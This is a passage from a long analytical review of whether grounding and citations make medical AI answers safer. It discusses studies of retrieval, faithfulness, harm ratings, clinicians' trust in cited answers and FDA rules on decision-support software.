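The last two versions were about equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain the gain of 13.2 points in safety (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 15.9). One published example suggests how faithfulness could help. Asked about a man with diabetes and a past heart attack, both versions recommended the same two drugs, one of them empagliflozin. The version rewarded only for correct answers added that a trial of empagliflozin had found 38% fewer major cardiovascular events. The real reduction was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The faithful version retrieved the trial report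 and got this right. A patient who believed the inflated figure might accept side effects that the real benefit doesn't justify.

But the first two columns of the table are hard to reconcile with a simple link between grounding and safety. Unsupported claims nearly doubled, yet the safety score didn't fall. The rise in accuracy may have offset the harm from the unsupported claims. Search-R1, another agent trained only on final answers, shows a similar pattern. Of its claims, 25.2% were unsupported, but it scored 52.7 for safety, higher than 11 of the other 13 systems in the comparison.

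GPT-5.5 scored grounding and safety on different questions, so no answer has both scores. It is also unclear what the safety score measured. For the health conversations, Chen and colleagues refer to a rubric that covers correctness, relevance, factual support, consistency and overclaiming. It has no separate item for safety, and better citations could have raised the score directly. Three physicians also rated the safety of 200 answers, but the paper gives only their level of agreement, not the ratings.

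The reward applied to the model's summary of its evidence, not to the text a patient reads. In another published example, a user had diarrhea two weeks after starting the diabetes drug metformin. The answer ended with an uncited sentence advising them to contact a doctor promptly if they had severe dehydration or blood in their stool. A physician gave the answer full marks for safety and praised its criteria for seeking help. A strict faithfulness check would have counted that sentence against the answer, as it would the warning about a blood clot. So some of the safety gain may come from sentences that the faithfulness reward never checked.

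#### The models tested for Zanzibar

The tests of *MAM-AI*, the assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, also favor faithful models. The developer compared two models small enough to run on a phone, Gemma 4 and Gemma 3n, with the much larger Qwen3.5, testing each with three prompts. One set of judges checked faithfulness on 2,989 questions, for which the models received ideal passages. Another judge rated harm on 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, for which the models had to use whatever passages the search found.

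| | Gemma 4 | Gemma 3n | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful answers | 2.6–3.6% | 6.3–6.7% | 1.0–3.7% |
| Potentially harmful answers | 12.8–17.0% | 24.4–31.4% | 4.2–12.5% |
| Dangerous answers with each prompt, out of 312 | 0, 1, 0 | 4, 11, 15 | 1, 0, 0 |

The nine combinations of model and prompt rank similarly on unfaithful answers and on potentially harmful ones, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Different judges scored the two properties, so a single judge's taste can't have produced this agreement. But the nine results come from only three models, so they are far from independent.

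Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, reexamined the answers flagged as dangerous, but no clinician reviewed any of the answers. Claude upheld about 21 of the 30 flags against Gemma 3n. In one of the upheld cases, Gemma 3n recommended the antibiotic ceftriaxone for a jaundiced newborn, in whom it can cause brain damage. In another, it gave about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis. Claude rejected the only flag against Gemma 4, whose answer was standard first aid for choking. That left Gemma 4 with no dangerous answers in 312 cases, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

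The developer's choice of Gemma 4 was sensible on these numbers, but they don't show that its faithfulness made it safer, because a more capable model could be both more faithful and safer. In a separate test without retrieval, where the models had no sources to be faithful to, the rate of harmful answers fell from 26% for a model with 2 billion parameters to between 6% and 9% for models with 26 to 33 billion. Harm can also change while faithfulness barely does. When the prompt changed from the plainest to the most detailed, Gemma 3n's dangerous answers rose from 4 to 15, while its unfaithful answers rose only from 6.3% to 6.7%.

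### Adding retrieval to the same model

Testing the same model with and without retrieval removes differences in capability between models from the comparison. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models this way on 50 questions about the German guideline on mouth cancer. An AI judge, which was not told which answers had used retrieval, flagged any answer that contradicted the guideline or established knowledge, or that invented specifics. Retrieval cut the number of flagged answers from 106 out of 250 (42%) to 10 (4%).

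This is a large effect, and all five models showed it. GPT-5's rate fell from 28% to 4%. Vollmer and colleagues found similar drops on 25 more questions (32% to 1%) and on 20 questions about another guideline (40% to 4%). Retrieval also shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264, which leaves less room for mistakes, but the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for answer length.

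Accuracy improved less evenly. On a five-point scale, the three weaker models gained between 0.72 and 0.94 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 0.36 and GPT-5 gained 0.30, and neither gain was statistically significant. The stronger models already scored above 4, so they had little room to improve.

The benchmark shows that retrieval helps a model report a guideline correctly. It does not show that the advice is safe, because the reference answers came from the same guideline that the models retrieved, and nobody rated harm. If the researchers had used the 2009 European guideline on beta-blockers, retrieval would probably have improved the scores while making the advice more dangerous. Only 5 of the 50 questions described a patient, so the benchmark also provides little evidence about applicability to individual patients.

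Three surgeons also scored the answers, and their accuracy ratings showed nearly the same improvement. But the surgeons could tell 98.5% of the time whether an answer had used retrieval, even though the researchers had removed the citations, so their expectations may have influenced their scores. In an earlier round, they flagged hallucinations in 7.3% of answers from a GPT-5 system with the guideline and in only 1.3% of answers from the much smaller Mistral model without it. Vollmer and colleagues don't consider the two rounds comparable, but the contrast suggests that hallucination rates depend heavily on how answers are judged.

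#### When the instructions change too

Improvements attributed to retrieval can also come from changes that developers make at the same time. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 questions that patients might ask after surgery. With retrieval, its average faithfulness rose from 3.7 to 4.5 out of 5. Its safety score, the number of appropriate refusals on 30 questions unrelated to postoperative care, rose from 0 to 27.

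This result doesn't show that grounding made the model safer, because Prabha and colleagues had told the version with retrieval when to refuse and had given the plain version only the question. They had also used the same 30 questions while developing the improved versions. A version with extra training and no retrieval refused all 30, so retrieval wasn't necessary for refusal. The researchers acknowledge that the result mostly reflects how well the models followed instructions.

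Refusing an unrelated question is also a narrow kind of safety. The 120 questions about postoperative care, including 20 emergencies, are more informative. Blinded clinicians judged 85% of the plain model's answers correct. The share was 91.7% with retrieval, which was not a statistically significant difference, and 96.7% with retrieval and extra training, which was a significant one.

#### When retrieval makes answers worse

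Retrieval slightly reduced the quality of answers in an unusually large expert evaluation by Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. Eighteen medical experts evaluated 800 answers from GPT-4o and a small Llama 3.1 model to 200 questions, half from real patients and half from practice material for the US medical licensing exam. With retrieval, the share of answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama.

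Much of the problem came from the search. Only 22% of the retrieved passages contained any of the information needed for a good answer, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. The models then cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

Several of the errors came from using retrieved information that didn't apply to the question. Without retrieval, GPT-4o said that a level of 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin was normal. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL, which didn't fit the case. Another user asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time. GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 mg, apparently because several retrieved studies had used that dose, though their use of it doesn't make it the safest.

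Retrieval could also lead a model to leave out essential points. When the search missed such a point, Llama covered it 44.8% of the time, compared with 51.3% without retrieval. Kim and colleagues found that coverage rose when the search succeeded and the model cited what it found, from 50.5% to 56.9% for Llama and from 68.2% to 71.7% for GPT-4o.

A defender of grounding can fairly reply that these are mostly failures of search. When Kim and colleagues filtered out irrelevant passages and reworded the queries, Llama 3.1's accuracy on one set of exam questions was 12 points higher than without retrieval. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets and nothing on the other three. Both models are old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages.

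Improving the search doesn't always improve the answers. When MAM-AI's developer upgraded its search, the retrieved passages became more relevant, but the answers stayed about the same. Gemma 4 gave harmful answers about 16% of the time both with and without retrieval.

A faithful model also loses more accuracy when the search fails. When Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with passages meant for other questions, the accuracy of the version trained to be faithful fell from 75.1% to 58.5%, while that of the version rewarded only for correct answers fell from 74.6% to 69.4%. The less faithful model ended up 11 points more accurate because it had mostly been answering from memory.

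### How harm divides between grounded and ungrounded answers

Even if grounding greatly reduces the risk of harm, most harmful answers may still be grounded. Consider 1,000 answers from an invented system:

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 19 | 931 | 950 | 2% |
| Not grounded | 10 | 40 | 50 | 20% |
| Total | 29 | 971 | 1,000 | 2.9% |

Grounded answers here are one-tenth as likely to be harmful as ungrounded ones. But 19 of the 29 harmful answers are grounded, because nearly all of the answers are.

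Suppose the developer fixes all 50 ungrounded answers, making them as safe as the rest. One of them would then be harmful instead of ten, and the total number of harmful answers would fall from 29 to 20. All 20 would pass a faithfulness check. The improvement is worthwhile, but the developer could prevent about as much harm by leaving the ungrounded answers alone and halving the risk among the grounded ones.

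The split depends on how many answers are grounded. If *g* is the share of answers that are grounded, and an ungrounded answer is *R* times as likely to be harmful, then most harmful answers are grounded when

g / (1 − g) > R

With R = 10, most harmful answers are grounded once more than about 91% of all answers are. If 80% of answers were grounded, 29% of the harmful ones would be too, and that share would rise to 91% if 99% of answers were grounded. So as developers improve grounding, total harm should fall, but a faithfulness check will catch a shrinking share of what remains.

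A study that reports only average grounding and average harm can't show this split. If researchers published only that 95% of this system's 1,000 answers were grounded and 2.9% were harmful, the rate of harm among grounded answers could be anywhere from zero, if all 29 harmful answers were among the 50 ungrounded ones, to 3.1%, if all 29 were grounded.

Separate averages for faithfulness and harm are more informative when harm is more common than unfaithfulness, because some harmful answers in the same set must then be faithful. With the prompt that MAM-AI uses, 3.3% of Gemma 4's answers were unfaithful and 15.7% were potentially harmful. If both rates held for the same set of answers, at least 12.4% of all answers would be faithful but potentially harmful, or nearly four fifths of the potentially harmful ones.

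This is only a rough indication, because the two rates come from different questions, and the ideal passages in the faithfulness test probably made unfaithful answers rarer than they would be in use. The judges may also have missed some. An estimate that corrects for this puts the unfaithful share at 23.1%, high enough that every harmful answer could be unfaithful. The developer distrusts that estimate, with some reason, since the same correction gives an unfaithful share of 96% for Qwen3.5 with the prompt that made it the most faithful of all before correction. The correction penalizes long answers for adding sound information that the three supplied passages don't contain.

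Studies should therefore report the rate of harm among fully faithful answers:

harmful answers in which the sources support every claim / all answers in which the sources support every claim

In the invented system, 19 of the 950 grounded answers are unsafe, so inferring safety from grounding fails 2% of the time. Also reporting the unsafe rate among the other answers, here 10 of 50, or 20%, would show how much grounding helps.

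None of the five studies reports this rate, though Kim and colleagues come closest. When a model cited a relevant passage for a statement, the statement was false 2.9% of the time for GPT-4o and 6.2% for Llama. But a passage counted as relevant if it contained something essential to the question, even if it didn't support that particular statement. The experts also judged whether statements were true, not whether they were harmful, and a true statement can still be harmful, such as the ibuprofen advice to the man on warfarin.

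Agnoli and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews doesn't give the rate either, because it didn't measure harm. Chen and colleagues may already have the data for a first estimate, because their physicians rated the same 200 answers for both safety and use of evidence.

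## Whether readers and clinicians catch the failure

Citations might make an answer safe even if its sources don't, because a doubtful reader can check them. Google has made this argument in a legal dispute over false AI-generated claims, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. The argument works only if readers open the sources and recognize what is wrong.

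### How often people open the sources

Most people don't open the sources an AI answer cites. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. When a search produced an AI summary, people clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one.

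These figures cover all kinds of searches, and people may check health answers more carefully than others. But even if they opened the sources ten times as often, people still wouldn't click a source in 90% of visits.

The few chatbot users who click through to sources often do so to check information. In Reuters Institute data on news, reported by The Decoder, 44% of those who clicked through wanted to verify facts and 43% wanted to check the source.

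### What citations do to trust

Citations also affect readers who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people recruited online each typed ten questions of their own into a website and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote all the answers, and the researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. Some of those shown citations got the top Google results for the answer's text, while others got random links left over from earlier participants' questions. The website added all the links after ChatGPT had written the text, so none of the answers was grounded in them.

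Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for demographics, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with none.

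Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the difference in trust ratings was only an eighth of a point, which could easily be chance. Their regression also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes every result look more certain than it is. The evidence that relevant citations raise trust is stronger, though that effect is also modest.

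The website counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address, even if they didn't open the page. People still checked only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), and 114 of the 197 people who saw citations never checked one.

People had less trust in answers whose citations they checked. What they found may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious, as Ding and colleagues had predicted. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. When people checked a random citation, they gave the answer an average trust rating of 7.55, about the same as for an answer with no citation. But discovering an irrelevant link didn't noticeably lower their trust in the website's later answers.

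### What a reader can check from a citation

*When fluency outpaces provenance* sets out three questions about any cited source. They differ in how much the reader has to know:

| Question | What the reader needs | Can a citation settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A working link | Usually |
| Does it support the claim? | The relevant passage, and the ability to understand it | Often, if the text is free to read and in plain language |
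| Is it adequate for this person and this action? | The strength of the evidence, who took part in the studies, what the answer left out, and the reader's own medical details | Rarely |

The 80-year-old woman with failing kidneys reads that spironolactone reduces the risk of death by 30% and clicks on the link to the RALES abstract. She finds a real article in a leading journal that reports the 30% figure. But the abstract doesn't mention that the trial excluded people with high creatinine, and she may not know her own level. A cardiologist with her chart could work out in a minute or two that the trial is a poor guide for her, but the citation would be of little help in doing so.

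Opening the source helps more when it contains the fact the answer left out. The source for the answer about double mastectomies did, so a woman who read all of it could have corrected the misleading implication. But she would have needed a reason to keep reading after she found the sentence that matched the answer.

The paper suggests that citations may instead act as a "stopping cue" when checking is hard, so that readers see them and look no further. It distinguishes sources that are merely available from those that people can use with reasonable effort. Few people can use a link to a paywalled article in technical English, for example, even though the link is available to everyone. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test its framework. The mouse movements in the trust experiment are consistent with a stopping cue, but also with participants simply being indifferent, since nobody's health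 depended on the answers.

### How doctors judge cited answers

Doctors are much better equipped than patients to decide whether a source is adequate. For *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, Super, Bawa and Asan (2026) interviewed 15 primary care doctors in the United States and the Netherlands who had used language models at work. To check an answer, some relied on their own knowledge and gut feeling or challenged the model with further questions, and some looked at the references. One Dutch doctor uses the search product Perplexity because it shows its sources, and he is suspicious of answers that cite sites he considers unreliable.

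That habit is sensible, and would catch an answer about stem cells that relied on a clinic's advertising. But it checks the publisher's reputation, so it would not have caught the 2009 beta-blocker guideline. Some of the Dutch doctors went further. They had noticed that models tend to give American standards, so they asked for Dutch ones in their prompts. Super and colleagues conducted 15 interviews, some arranged through their own contacts, so they can show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

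Developers can make checking easier by linking each claim to a passage instead of listing sources at the end. In a randomized trial led by Lisa Adams, clinicians saw AI recommendations on cancer treatment broken down into single claims, each linked to a guideline. They trusted these recommendations substantially more than ones with traditional explanations, according to Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. (Adams is also one of that paper's authors.)

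More trust is an improvement only if the claims are accurate. Vladika and colleagues tested the underlying method, which checks each claim against freshly retrieved guideline passages and rewrites any that GPT-4o judges false. On real cases from a hospital's cancer board, the method improved half of the answers and made 7.5% worse. But it caught only 46% of the incorrect claims in those cases and 25% of the hallucinations. Before correction, only about one claim in 20 was inaccurate and one in 100 was hallucinated. The errors the method missed could still have had a guideline link, like every other claim.

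The links were also imperfect. On another set of questions, the method's first choice of passage was right 75% of the time, so a clinician who opened the link would sometimes have landed in the wrong part of the guideline. This error is worse if the clinician doesn't notice it.

### Whether doctors' trust tracked correctness

The best evidence comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported that answer and could then change their own. The researchers hid the sources' names so that reputation couldn't influence the judgments.

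Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they did when they disagreed with the system depended heavily on the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI's answer | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

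Answers that looked supported were more often right. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the percentages imply that the system was right on 143 of the 154 where most of them saw support (93%) and on 25 of the other 38 (66%). Of its 24 wrong answers, 11 looked supported. A physician who accepted only the answers that looked supported would have accepted mostly correct ones, but also nearly half of the system's mistakes.

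The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, so they are imprecise. Chanda and colleagues also didn't control which answers looked supported. A physician who found an answer convincing for other reasons may have been more likely to see support in its citations. If so, the citations changed fewer minds than the table suggests.

On the other hand, the study made checking unusually easy, because the website required a judgment on every passage and highlighted the relevant sentences. Doctors in a busy clinic would presumably look less closely.

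Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could have supported an incorrect answer, so the physicians must have mistaken a passage on the right topic for support. This was probably the usual mistake in their study, but a source can also support a wrong answer. The 2009 guideline, for example, supported starting beta-blockers before high-risk surgery. A doctor could read such a passage carefully, judge correctly that it supports the answer, and still be misled.

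Other research also suggests that doctors' resistance to bad advice is limited. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that experienced primary care physicians withstood AI errors better than less experienced users. But clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to defer to it. Many people who use an AI system to look something up also see its answer before forming their own view.

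Cues about whether an answer is correct may help readers more than cues about its source. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which contained serious planted errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

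### Independent review in US law

US law exempts some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device, partly on the condition that it is intended to let health care professionals check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added this exemption to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, the software can't analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must use medical information, which can include published studies and guidelines, to support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The developer must also intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

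*Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance the FDA revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Beyond a list of references, it advises developers to describe in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it uses and how it arrives at a recommendation. It also advises them to have the software alert the professional when patient information is missing or unusual. An alert that the woman's creatinine level was missing would help her cardiologist far more than a second link to RALES.

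The guidance excludes software intended for urgent decisions from the exemption, because a professional wouldn't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also excludes software that advises patients or caregivers, since the exemption covers only recommendations to professionals. A product without the exemption is a medical device only if it is also intended for a medical purpose, and the developer of a general search engine or chatbot can say that it isn't.

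The rule is sensible about who can review evidence and when, but whether a tool is exempt depends on how its developer intends it to be used. A reference tool meant for unhurried use could keep its exemption even if some doctors used it in emergencies without opening a source. On OpenEvidence, emergency medicine had the highest share of questions from outside the clinician's own field, so emergency doctors, who have the least time to check sources, may also be the least able to judge them.

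Review also does not guarantee that a professional will catch the error. The physicians in the dermatology study reviewed the cited passages for every answer and still usually gave up a correct answer when wrong advice seemed to have support.

Vladika and colleagues note that medical chatbots using retrieval may qualify as Class IIa devices in the European Union, and they treat traceability as part of what regulation there requires.

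### Whether cited answers are still better than uncited ones

Defenders of citations can still argue that an answer with checkable sources is better than the same answer without them, and some evidence supports this. Physicians in the dermatology study nearly always resisted wrong advice when no citation seemed to support it, a warning they couldn't have had from an answer without citations.

In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), thirty urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that shows in-line references and previews of the source text. They rated UroBot higher for correct recommendations (73% against 50%) and for sources they could verify (84% against 35%). UroBot also had retrieval, which probably improved the recommendations themselves, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of citations. The comparison covered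 only ten cases.

The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 11 of 57 studies reported clinicians' trust matching the AI's competence. In one, explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. Three of the 11 also reported problems such as overreliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

Citations are a stronger safeguard when someone other than the reader checks them. Agnoli and colleagues could audit AI Overviews because Google attaches citations to them. If one researcher finds a dangerous mismatch between an answer and its source, Google can correct the answer for all future readers, so a 1% click rate is a poor measure of this benefit.

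Citations can also make people more willing to act on bad answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 950 of 1,000 answers are safe to act on and that adding citations persuades an extra 10% of readers to act, whether or not the answer is safe. Then 95 more people follow good advice and 5 more follow bad advice. The citations do more harm than good if following bad advice is more than 19 times as harmful as following good advice is beneficial. That could be true when the good advice eases a sprain and the bad advice causes a serious bleed.

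This calculation doesn't require anyone to check anything. If readers rarely open the sources, the most important number is how many of the cited answers are safe, which the studies comparing grounding with safety don't report. The dermatology study can't supply it either. It recorded 110 corrections and 23 harmful reversals, but without a group that saw the same answers uncited, nobody can tell how many of either the citations caused.

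Citations are therefore worth having, and they work best against invented sources and unsupported claims. They help the man on warfarin less, because the source behind "Ibuprofen relieves the pain of a sprain" supports that claim, and reading it may make him more confident. He is most likely to learn of the danger if the page also has a warning about blood thinners and he scrolls down far enough to see it.

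## How to detect answers that are grounded but harmful

A grounded but harmful answer passes every attribution check, so detecting one requires judging separately what would happen to a person who acted on it. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, but they rarely test the same answers for both attribution and harm.

### A test for a single answer

The definition becomes a usable test if someone checks three things about the same answer:

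1. The cited sources support every claim.
2. The sources are reputable under a rule fixed in advance, such as a list of accepted journals, guideline bodies and hospitals.
3. A competent clinician who knows the case judges that acting on the answer would leave the person worse off than the best option available to them.

An answer is grounded but harmful if it meets all three conditions. A language model can do most of the checking for the first, and the list determines whether the answer meets the second. The third requires a clinician's judgment, which is expensive. Ideally, the clinician should decide before looking at the citations, because a respected journal's name could influence the decision.

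*Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, has an example that may meet the test. A physician successfully treated a heart patient by reducing the number of pills the patient took. OpenEvidence followed the guidelines and recommended a higher dose of furosemide, a diuretic. It missed a prescribing cascade, in which doctors prescribe one drug to treat the side effects of another. One patient's recovery doesn't prove that the higher dose would have done harm, but a clinician who knew the case had good reason to reject the answer.

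The clinician needs to know the user's circumstances because the same answer can be safe for one person and unsafe for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. A model judge rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with a particular profile. For the most vulnerable users, the average rating of the same answers fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The researchers didn't validate the judge against human ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

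A published "safety" score may not measure whether a model's answers are harmful. Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025) note in *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* that safety evaluations often check whether a model refuses harmful requests. The man on warfarin who asks about his sprained ankle isn't making a harmful request, so a test of refusals would not include his question.

### Rating what an answer recommends and omits

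The most thorough harm ratings come from NOHARM, a benchmark that Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues presented in *First, do NOHARM* (2025). A different team built SourceCheckup. NOHARM has 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent electronically to specialists. Each case also has ten variants with changes to details that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

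For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm, 9 means that omitting it could cause severe harm, and 4 to 6 means that the action is debatable. The researchers counted a harm as severe only if all three physicians did.

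A model grader then compares an AI system's answer with the list. It records an error of omission if the answer leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if the answer recommends an action rated 3 or lower.

Across 20 language models and four clinical retrieval tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The retrieval tools had the lowest error rates, which is further evidence that grounding helps, although their developers had probably tuned them for medicine in other ways. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was better than no advice, though not necessarily as good as the best available option.

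Strict grading partly explains the share of omissions. The grader often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the missing actions were also counseling or follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told.

NOHARM catches the harms of omission that attribution scores ignore, but it doesn't evaluate citations, so it can't show how many of the harmful answers were grounded. Extending it would take little extra work if the researchers kept the citations from the four retrieval tools. An attribution check on those tools' answers would then show how often fully grounded answers are harmful, which no study has reported.

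Patients' questions may carry similar risks. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study of 222 patient questions in which 5% to 13% of answers were unsafe, depending on the model. An average score can also hide a topic on which answers are dangerous. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omission on a scale from 0 to 4. In one harm-reduction scenario, GPT-5.2's response scored 4, while none of the other five models scored above 2.

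### Rubrics written by physicians

Physicians can also write down in advance what a good answer to each question should contain. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, the source of the questions in Agnoli and colleagues' audit. The successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries, each with its own rubric, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

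A rubric can reward a warning that the retrieved passages don't contain. For example, a physician could write the criterion "tells the user to see a doctor today if the calf is swollen or warm". If no passage supported that warning, deleting it from an answer would lower the rubric score but raise the faithfulness score.

But points for other criteria can make up for a dangerous omission. Suppose a rubric for the question about the sprained ankle gives 5 points for each of ten useful statements and 10 points for warning about warfarin. An answer that includes everything except the warning scores 50 out of 60, or 83%, and could still cause a serious bleed. *ClinConsensus* describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory because strengths can offset gaps in this way. Its own scoring is conjunctive, with a threshold, so that strengths don't simply cancel out gaps. A simpler rule for detecting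 harm would be to fail any answer that misses a criterion the physicians marked as critical.

*GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and the strength of the medical evidence. GAPS generates its criteria automatically from guidelines, using GRADE. This makes the criteria easier to trace, but errors in the guidelines can carry over into them. In 2012, criteria based on the European guideline would have rewarded an answer for recommending beta-blockers before high-risk surgery, and many physicians would probably have written the same criterion.

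### Changing one fact about the patient

A paired test gives a system the same passages twice but changes one decisive fact about the patient the second time. If the advice should change and doesn't, the system probably isn't using that fact. Attribution scores don't provide this information.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) describes how to build pairs of questions that differ in only one explicit fact about the patient. The researchers turn each recommendation from an authoritative source into a rule that depends on such a fact, and check the rule against the source by hand. They then write the questions, which experts validate.

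For the sprained ankle, a tester could supply two passages every time. One states that ibuprofen relieves the pain of a sprain, and the other that it raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take warfarin. The tester then asks "What will help a sprained ankle?" with one of three sentences added, ten times each. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Sentence added to the question | Answers recommending ibuprofen with no warning |
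|---|---|
| "I take no medicines." | 10 of 10 |
| "I take warfarin." | 7 of 10 |
| "I'm left-handed." | 10 of 10 |

All 27 of these answers could score 1.0 for faithfulness, but the seven in the middle row are dangerous. The supplied text included the warning every time, so the tester also knows that the search didn't cause the problem.

The left-handed version is a control, which paired tests need because models also change their answers for no good reason. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added short descriptions of race and sex to 150 exam questions and found that 20.3% of the answers changed. The added text also gave a default age of 45, even before a question about a newborn, so some of the changes may have been justified. Still, without a control, a tester who saw the advice change in the warfarin version might conclude that the drug caused the change when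 the answer had only varied at random.

An answer that always includes the warning about blood thinners is safe in all three versions, even though it doesn't change. So a paired test should flag unchanged answers for review, and a clinician or a fixed rule should decide whether the advice was unsafe for the patient on warfarin.

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge if a prescription is safe for a particular patient. It contains 5,001 invented prescriptions for 87 common drugs, each with a 20-field patient profile. Removing the profile barely changed the verdicts of models without special training. One of those models was 84.1% accurate with the profile, so models could probably infer many of the answers from the wording of the prescriptions.

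Training on the profiles helped. The most accurate model was right 94.5% of the time, missing 4% of the unsafe prescriptions and wrongly flagging 7.2% of the safe ones. These results are for drugs that weren't used in training. However, medical students reviewed only about a tenth of the scenarios, and the profiles were much tidier than real medical records.

A paired test can cover only the facts that a tester thinks to change, and real users often don't mention the decisive one. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal details to each question, first using those that users said they would be most likely to mention, and then those that professionals considered most relevant. Neither set fully closed the gap between the two safety scores. Testers should therefore include a version that leaves out the decisive fact, and give credit to a system that asks about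 other medicines or states the exception anyway.

### Checking the evidence behind the answer

A reviewer can also check whether the evidence is strong enough to justify the answer's confidence. The reviewer finds a review that grades the evidence on the same question, compares that grade with the answer's wording (such as "may" for low certainty), and checks that the review is current and that its trials resemble the reader's situation. Software can do parts of this. For example, Caruzzo and colleagues' software checks that the evidence concerns the right drug. The method catches overstated claims and claims based on trials of patients unlike the reader. It can't help where nobody has graded the evidence, and it misses errors in the grade itself.

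Errors of date and country are easier to test for on a large scale. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn 436 articles from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, into 4,561 test scenarios. It compared editions to find recommendations that had changed since December 2025 or that differed between the United States and other countries.

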